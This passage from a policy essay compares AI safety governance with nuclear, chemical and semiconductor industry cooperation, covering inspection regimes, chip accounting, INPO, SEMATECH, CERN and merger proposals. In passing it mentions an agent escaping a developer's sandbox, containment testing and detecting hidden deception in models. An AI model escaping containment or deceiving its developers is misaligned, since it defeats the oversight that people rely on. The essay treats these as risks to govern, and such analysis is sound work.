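| Did inspection go ahead? | Yes | No | Yes | Not yet |

The AI industry does best on consultation. OpenAI and Anthropic are already proposing rules and criticising each other's measurements, much as chemical companies did in Geneva. But the AI discussion is mainly among American companies, whereas the chemical industry's group spoke for manufacturers in several rival countries. There is no equivalent of the Canberra conference that includes DeepSeek and Alibaba.

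Companies will probably be slow to trust an inspectorate until they have tested its secrecy rules. Anthropic's embedded evaluators are in effect a long trial inspection, although Anthropic chose them. A trial like the one at Luling would also be useful. An international team could inspect a developer, with one expert assigned to learn as much as possible about how it trains its models. If the expert learned little, the company would have less reason to refuse a real inspection. If the expert learned a lot, the company would know what information it needed to protect.

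The lack of a penalty for staying out is probably the easiest gap for governments to fill, at least technically. The chemical treaty restricted trade with outsiders, and an AI agreement could do the same with advanced chips. It could also reward members. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests studying the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which gives countries in good standing access to nuclear technology and training. Neither approach would do much to persuade the United States, which already has the best chips and models.

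#### Which nuclear tools would transfer

Several company leaders have endorsed the idea of an atomic energy agency for AI. Krawec takes no position on that. She instead goes through 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate countries and looks for an AI equivalent of each, judging how hard it would be technically, institutionally and politically, and how soon it could start. She discusses three in detail:

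| IAEA tool | AI equivalent | Feasibility | Whose agreement it needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Database of public information | Public database of model releases, research, patents and chip shipments | High | Nobody's |
| Voluntary reports by countries | Extra reports by developers on incidents, audits and attack tests | Medium | The developers' |
| Itemised list of nuclear material | Confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre | Low | A body able to demand it |

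The ratings are lower for tools that need more consent, so they reflect political difficulty more than technical difficulty. Krawec rates the hardware list low because no authority exists to demand it, even though counting chips is fairly easy by comparison. The database also takes little work to run. The IAEA's version collects new material twice a day, and its analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day sorting it. But the database contains only public information, so a company can keep what it most wants to hide from appearing there.

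More importantly, Krawec points out that the IAEA compares what countries declare with what its inspectors find and what other sources reveal. A false declaration is risky when it has to match two other sets of evidence. An AI inspectorate could compare a company's hardware list with chip sales records and with the electricity its data centres use. If a company declared 100,000 chips that each needed 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, its site should use about 150 megawatts. If the site used 220 megawatts, the company would have to explain the difference.

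The accounting used for nuclear material also works for chips. If a company starts the year with 100,000 chips, buys 40,000, scraps 10,000 and ends with 125,000, then 5,000 are missing. If each chip can do 10^15 useful operations a second, the missing ones could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 230 days. That is more computing than Anthropic used to train most of its 2026 models, so inspectors would need to count chips quite accurately. They would also need to know what the other 125,000 chips were doing, because those could finish the same run in a little over nine days.

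Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* notes that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether countries can verify it. Governments may therefore find it easier to agree on limits to computing power than to model capabilities, even though capabilities are closer to what worries them.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Inspectors can't detect copied software by calculating how much material is missing. If someone steals a kilogram of uranium, the plant has a kilogram less, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. Copying also makes an inspector's mistake more serious. A competitor who learned a chemical recipe at Luling would still have had to build a factory, whereas someone with stolen weights needs only enough computers to run them. Frontier developers could reasonably insist on classing weights as information that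 never leaves the premises, and let inspectors test models only on the company's own machines.

AI systems can also change much faster than factories. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, thinks it plausible that a specific but dangerous change to an AI system could take hours, minutes or even seconds, although the most dangerous activities might take months. The two-hour rule for centrifuge plants would be useless against the fast changes, since a company could delete a file or move a job to another data centre before inspectors got inside. Permanent monitoring would be better, and Brundage hopes that trustworthy AI auditors could eventually do some of it, though inspectors would then have to verify the auditors as well.

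Slow negotiation is a related problem. Governments took about two decades to agree on the chemical treaty, during which the Soviet Union developed a new class of nerve agents, the Novichoks. The treaty's general ban covered them, because it applies to any toxic chemical made as a weapon, but members only agreed to add them to its lists of controlled chemicals in 2019. AI changes faster than nerve agents. Rules written in 2006 would have been irrelevant by 2026, and even rules written in 2024 might already miss the most important risks. An AI treaty would need a way to update its technical limits without renegotiating the whole agreement.

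There are also very few frontier developers. This makes inspection easier, because each could have a permanent team of inspectors, whereas the OPCW has to choose which of thousands of plants to inspect. However, confidentiality is harder to protect with so few companies. An inspectorate can publish figures on thousands of plants without exposing any of them, but if it reported that one of six leading AI developers had missed a safety target, competitors and journalists would soon guess which. Each company also has more bargaining power, since an agreement without OpenAI or Google would hardly be worth having.

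The most important difference is what companies would have to give up. Chemical manufacturers no longer wanted to make weapons, and electricity companies had never wanted to make bombs, so inspectors were checking for activities outside these companies' business. In AI, the ability that makes a model dangerous is often the one customers pay for. A model that can find weaknesses in software can both repair a bank's systems and break into them.

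The comparison therefore works better for some AI rules than others. Inspectors who check containment would share the company's goal, as at a chemical plant, because no developer wants its agents to escape from a test. Inspectors who enforce pacing, however, would be stopping the company from improving its main product, and none of the three industries agreed to anything like that.

### The danger of learning from three cases

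The table compares the three cases on four conditions: whether companies were consulted early, whether their secrets were protected, whether countries that stayed out were punished, and whether the things inspected could be counted. Inspection went ahead in the two cases where conditions were mostly favourable and failed in the third. This suggests that the conditions may help a treaty succeed, but all four rise and fall together, so three cases cannot show which of them mattered.

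Some of the fit could also be luck. A factor that has nothing to do with the outcome, and is equally likely to be present or absent in each case, would still match all three outcomes one time in eight. With five such factors, the chance that at least one matches perfectly is 1 − (7/8)^5, or about 49%. Hindsight could also have biased the scores, because anyone filling in the table already knows which talks failed. In 2000, someone answering the question about secrets might have rated the biological protocol higher, since it gave hosts more control than the chemical treaty did.

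The US government's position could also explain all three cases just as well. It wanted the nuclear and chemical treaties, but by 2001 it did not want the biological protocol. If its position decided the outcomes, even enthusiastic companies could not have saved the protocol, and frontier developers' support for an international inspectorate will achieve little while Washington rejects global governance of AI.

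## Rivals that pooled research or safety work

International inspection depends on governments, but companies can start some kinds of cooperation themselves. American nuclear operators began inspecting one another's plants after a serious accident, and American chipmakers did joint research while still competing. AI developers have discussed going much further, and even merging their laboratories.

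### Nuclear operators that inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misjudged what was happening. The same kind of valve had stuck at a plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but nobody had given Three Mile Island's operators a clear warning. By the end of the year, US nuclear companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect plants and pass on such lessons.

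INPO's inspection teams include staff from other companies' plants. The teams spend about two weeks at each plant, roughly every two years, and grade it from 1 (best) to 5. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but it shows them privately to the industry's chief executives, so an executive whose plant is badly run has to face the others. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) quotes Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, as saying that chief executives' involvement is the key to INPO's success.

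Bad grades also cost plants money, because the industry's mutual insurer considers them when setting premiums. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident does more damage than a plant's own insurance covers, the owners of every other US reactor must contribute, up to about $158 million per reactor under the limit set in 2023. The commentator Devanney argues that this made the operators each other's insurers, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

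Governments could create the same shared interest among AI developers. In the example of the two-firm race, a shared loss (L) of 50 leaves the firms in a prisoner's dilemma. If a law made both firms pay a further 50 whenever either caused a disaster, L would rise to 100, and a firm would do better to be careful if it was at least 81% confident that its rival would be careful too. A payment of 150 would lower that threshold to 35%, but 150 is more than the prize, so a firm might go bankrupt before it could pay.

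Devanney gives INPO much more credit than the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is evidence that INPO needed the NRC. INPO criticised the plant repeatedly in the 1980s, and the owner did too little until the NRC shut the plant in 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing report, and the owner's most senior executives soon left.

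INPO gives the NRC some of its reports on condition that the NRC keeps them secret. A campaign group sued to see them, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them, partly because INPO had supplied them voluntarily. AI developers might want similar protection before they gave a common body candid accounts of their failures, although the public would then have to trust much of what that body said without seeing those accounts.

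The industry's record improved after the accident. According to Claims Journal, US reactors ran about 60% of the time a year later and more than 90% of the time by the late 2000s. INPO was not solely responsible, since the NRC also rewrote its rules in the same period. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* credits those reforms with helping to make the industry relatively safe.

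#### Why it was easy for them

In 1979 most American nuclear operators were regional monopolies. A household in Pennsylvania could not switch to an electricity company in Illinois, so an operator lost no customers by helping another run its plant. Operators also had a reason to help, because an accident at one plant might turn the public and the NRC against all of them. AI developers have a similar reason to prevent each other's accidents, but their customers can switch chatbots in minutes, so helping a rival could lose them customers.

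INPO survived when many states opened their electricity markets to competition from the late 1990s, which suggests that monopoly helped it start but was not necessary to keep it going. Even in those markets, a nuclear plant could usually sell everything it generated, so a better-run competitor did the plant little harm. AI companies compete more directly, because a better model takes customers from the others.

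Nuclear operators also extended the idea to other countries without a treaty. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which had Western and Soviet members from its start in 1989 and now covers nearly all the world's commercial reactors, including China's. Its teams review plants confidentially. Membership does not guarantee safety, since the owner of the Fukushima plant was a member when three reactors melted down there in 2011. But the association is good evidence that companies in rival countries will let each other's engineers review their plants when the visitors learn little they could sell.

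The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning would do part of INPO's work. Huxiu's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, gives its provisional name as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and its planned launch as late 2026 or early 2027. It would support independent evaluators inside the companies and help set up incident reporting. But unlike INPO, it would start without an insurer to penalise bad grades or an American regulator with clear legal power to halt unsafe training.

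### Chipmakers that shared their suppliers

American chipmakers competed for customers, and in the mid-1980s they were losing them to Japanese companies. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, recalled in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003) that Japanese factories got 98% of their silicon wafers through production, compared with 80% to 90% in the United States. In 1987, 14 American companies, including Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments, founded a research consortium called SEMATECH to improve how they made chips. The Defense Department, which did not want to depend on foreign chips, paid about half of SEMATECH's budget of roughly $200 million a year.

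Each SEMATECH member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million (Irwin and Klenow, 1996, *High-tech R&D subsidies*). A company with sales of $20 million would therefore have paid 5%, and one with sales of $5 billion only 0.3%. Smaller companies complained that they could not afford the fees or spare their best engineers, who would have to spend a year or more at SEMATECH's site in Texas.

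SEMATECH did not design or sell chips, and its members kept their product designs to themselves. At first they were wary of sharing even manufacturing information. William Spencer, a former chairman of SEMATECH, recalls in the National Academies' *A Lesson About Precompetitive Collaboration* that one company told its engineer to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet".

SEMATECH originally planned to run two shared production lines, using memory-chip technology from IBM and AT&T. Moore said this went badly, partly because some members expected to receive the next generation of technology while others wanted joint research on manufacturing. SEMATECH then turned to the companies that supplied its members' chipmaking machines. Its spending on projects with these suppliers rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991, more than half of its budget that year.

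*Using R&D Consortia for Commercial Innovation* (Webre, 1990), a study for the US Congress, suggests that members could agree on this work more easily because it affected competition among their suppliers but did not directly affect competition among themselves. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that SEMATECH had moved away from developing advanced manufacturing processes and towards giving money to toolmakers.

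AI developers also have suppliers, or could create them, and could jointly pay for sandbox software, outside testing companies and security hardware for data centres. If every developer bought its sandbox from the same supplier, that supplier could give them all the fix for a gap like the one behind OpenAI's September escape, and none of them would have to explain how they train their models. But an unnoticed flaw would also be in every developer's sandbox.

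SEMATECH at first made toolmakers wait a year before selling jointly developed machines to non-members, but dropped the rule in 1991 after complaints. A similar delay for AI safety tools would be much worse, since an accident at a developer outside the group could hurt everyone.

#### What happened to research spending

Irwin and Klenow tested two explanations of what SEMATECH did. Members' total research spending should have risen if SEMATECH committed them to research that each would otherwise have left to the others, and fallen if it let them share results instead of duplicating work. Irwin and Klenow compared members with other American semiconductor companies from 1970 to 1993, allowing for lasting differences between companies and for good and bad years.

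Irwin and Klenow estimated that membership lowered research spending by about 1.4% of sales. The members in their sample had sales of $20.7 billion in 1991, so this came to roughly $300 million a year, or 9% of the research spending of all the companies studied. They concluded that members had learned the same things for less money.

The estimate is shaky. Its sample included only six of the 14 founding members. In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang found serious reporting errors and could not reproduce many of the results. When they added more companies and years, the estimates remained very uncertain, though they thought members' spending had probably fallen somewhat. They put more weight on the fact that members kept paying after the government subsidy ended in 1996, and paid more than before.

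Irwin and Klenow's reasoning also helps to show what pooling might do to AI safety research. In their model, a company's effective research is

own research + (1 + g) × u × pooled research

where g is the government's contribution for each dollar from the companies, and u is how useful a pooled dollar is compared with one the company spends itself. Suppose three developers each spend $100 million on safety research and put $30 million of it into a pool of $90 million. With no subsidy and u at 0.6, each gets the equivalent of 70 + 0.6 × 90 = $124 million of research. With three equal members, pooling pays as long as u is above one third.

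But a developer that was content with $100 million worth of safety research could now get it for $76 million and spend the other $24 million on making its models more capable. A pooling agreement would therefore need to set a minimum for each company's total safety spending.

Pooling may also narrow the range of ideas researchers try. Issues in Science and Technology's *Collaborative R&D* warns that a shared industry vision is risky when a technology is young and nobody knows which approach will work. Much of AI alignment is in that position. The article also finds that most industry consortia focus on research that will produce usable results within three to five years, and that members still need their own researchers to use those results.

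A national consortium can also intensify competition between countries. SEMATECH was meant to help American companies beat Japanese ones, and it turned away a Japanese-owned applicant in 1988. It admitted foreign members only in the late 1990s, after the American industry had recovered. A safety consortium of American AI developers could also admit foreign members later, but Chinese developers would have little reason to trust it until then.

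### CERN has no customers

Advocates of a joint AI laboratory often cite CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve European states founded it in 1954, and it now has about two dozen members, which contribute roughly in proportion to their national incomes. Any one country would have struggled to pay for CERN's largest machines alone, and companies have not tried to build them because they could not sell the discoveries.

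CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results generally available. Both rules would be hard to apply to frontier AI. An AI laboratory's member states would all want the military uses, and publishing its model weights would give them to criminals and hostile governments. CERN also had no existing industry to buy out, whereas Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases alone equal several hundred years of CERN's budget.

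A state-funded safety research laboratory that published most of its work would be a closer match to CERN. It could study how to contain agents or detect deception in models a year or two old, without owning a frontier model. But new dangers tend to appear first in the newest models, so its findings might often come late.

### Who would own the models?

The main proposals for collaboration in AI differ in how much companies would have to give up. The entries below are judgements because none of the proposals has settled terms.

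| Proposal | Likely owner of the models | What investors would lose | What could be pooled first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI helps a rival that is ahead | The rival | OpenAI's investors lose their chance of winning the race | Safety tests, and computing power to run them |
| Joint international laboratory | The member states | Exclusive rights to future frontier models | Containment research and tests for dangerous abilities |
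| Merger of leading laboratories | The merged company's shareholders | Possibly nothing, and they might gain | Only what rivals may legally share, until regulators approve |
| Allied public-private partnership | Governments and companies together | Control of frontier training and part of the profit | Secure data centres, then a pilot project |

#### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if that project comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

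The promise was still in the charter on OpenAI's website in June 2026. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a newer statement from April, neither repeats nor withdraws it. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside, which goes further than the two documents do. Altman wrote that OpenAI expects periods when it will have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". Under the April text OpenAI would pause to cooperate and then carry on, whereas under the charter it would stop competing.

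OpenAI would decide for itself whether the charter's conditions were met. If it gave Anthropic a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and itself 65%, it could say that Anthropic was not ahead. It could also say that Anthropic did not share its values. In October, Altman reportedly told staff that OpenAI must not fall behind its competitors, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to stop competing with one of them.

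Keeping the promise would also cost investors more now that OpenAI has removed its cap on shareholders' returns, which it did when it restructured in 2025. The cap was meant to reduce the temptation to take dangerous risks for profit, and OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* mentioned it together with the charter clause. A non-profit foundation still controls the company, but according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' website, nine of the foundation's 11 directors are also on the company's board. Those nine would have to approve handing the lead to a rival of a company they also direct.

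#### Merging the laboratories

Altman has also discussed with his staff a merger of the leading laboratories, or a single institution that would do their frontier work and supply models to participating countries. Huxiu points out that each company's models, data, shareholders and government relationships are tied to its own business, and that a merger would move the power struggle inside the new institution without ending it.

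Investors might like a merger more than the public would. They would exchange their shares for shares in a company that had fewer competitors and so could spend less on competing and charge customers more. They would still have to agree on what each laboratory was worth, and Alphabet would have to separate Google DeepMind from the products that depend on it. Competition authorities would probably object, and American law forbids companies from running their businesses jointly before a merger clears review.

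How much safety improves when rivals join forces depends on who stays outside the group. In the simplest version of the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, with enmity and the weight of skill both set to 1, five teams produce an 80% chance of disaster. If three of them merge, leaving three teams in total, the chance falls to 67%. The model unrealistically treats the merged team as no stronger than the others. A big enough lead might give the merged team room to be careful, but it might make the two outsiders more desperate.

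#### A partnership led by governments

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models jointly with companies at heavily secured sites. The partnership would start with a pilot project and expand as governments learned from it. It would then absorb the remaining projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. The main reason to join would be access to advanced chips. Belfield argues that this project would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by a technology company or a single state.

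His case is based on cost. He expected that by 2030 a frontier training run could use 2 × 10^29 operations and as much electricity as a city of a million people, which would put it beyond almost any company. He acknowledged that the argument would be much weaker if developers found significantly more efficient methods, and they seem to have done so. Training most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than five times the computing he gives for GPT-4, a 2023 model. Developers still spend enormous sums on computing, but private investors have so far been willing to pay, so companies need a government partner less than he expected.

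A government that wanted such a partnership might therefore have to force companies to join or pay them generously to do so. It would also have to decide whether the companies could sell the resulting models. Sales might make the partnership a subsidy for the current leaders, but without them investors would lose most of what they had paid for.

### Can developers pool safety research alone?

Safety research can turn out to be capability research, which complicates any plan to pool safety work while keeping capability work private. Such a plan seems a natural compromise, and it follows SEMATECH's example of sharing tools but not products. The best example of the overlap is a project on which two competitors worked together.

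In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published a method for teaching AI systems goals that are hard to write down. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, was one of them. People watched pairs of short video clips of a system's behaviour and chose the one they preferred. A second model, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score, r, that predicted their choices:

probability of preferring A to B = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)]

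If the reward model gives clip A a score of 2 and clip B a score of 1, it predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. The system then trained to get high scores. With about 900 human comparisons, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a movement that would have been very difficult to specify in code.

The researchers developed the method largely for safety, because a system that pursues a badly specified goal can do harm. But it also made language models far more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, released later that year, used the same approach, as did its competitors, so the two laboratories' joint safety work helped start the commercial race.

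A model that finds errors in another model's code can help people supervise that model, but a developer can also use the corrections to train a model that writes better code. A company that shared its error-finding model with rivals would therefore be sharing a tool it could use to build its next product.

Other safety work is easier to separate from capability research. Incident reports, sandbox repairs and tests of what a model knows about biological weapons do little to make the recipient's next model more capable, although better containment may let a developer run more agents with less supervision. Developers could pool this work first. Research on what happens inside a model is harder to separate, because it might reveal both hidden deception and ways to train the model more efficiently. Methods that change how a model learns are the hardest to share.

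Even the easier work may require access to secret models. OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Researchers from a common pool could test each company's models without moving the weights, as METR's team does at Anthropic. The company would still decide which results its rivals could see.
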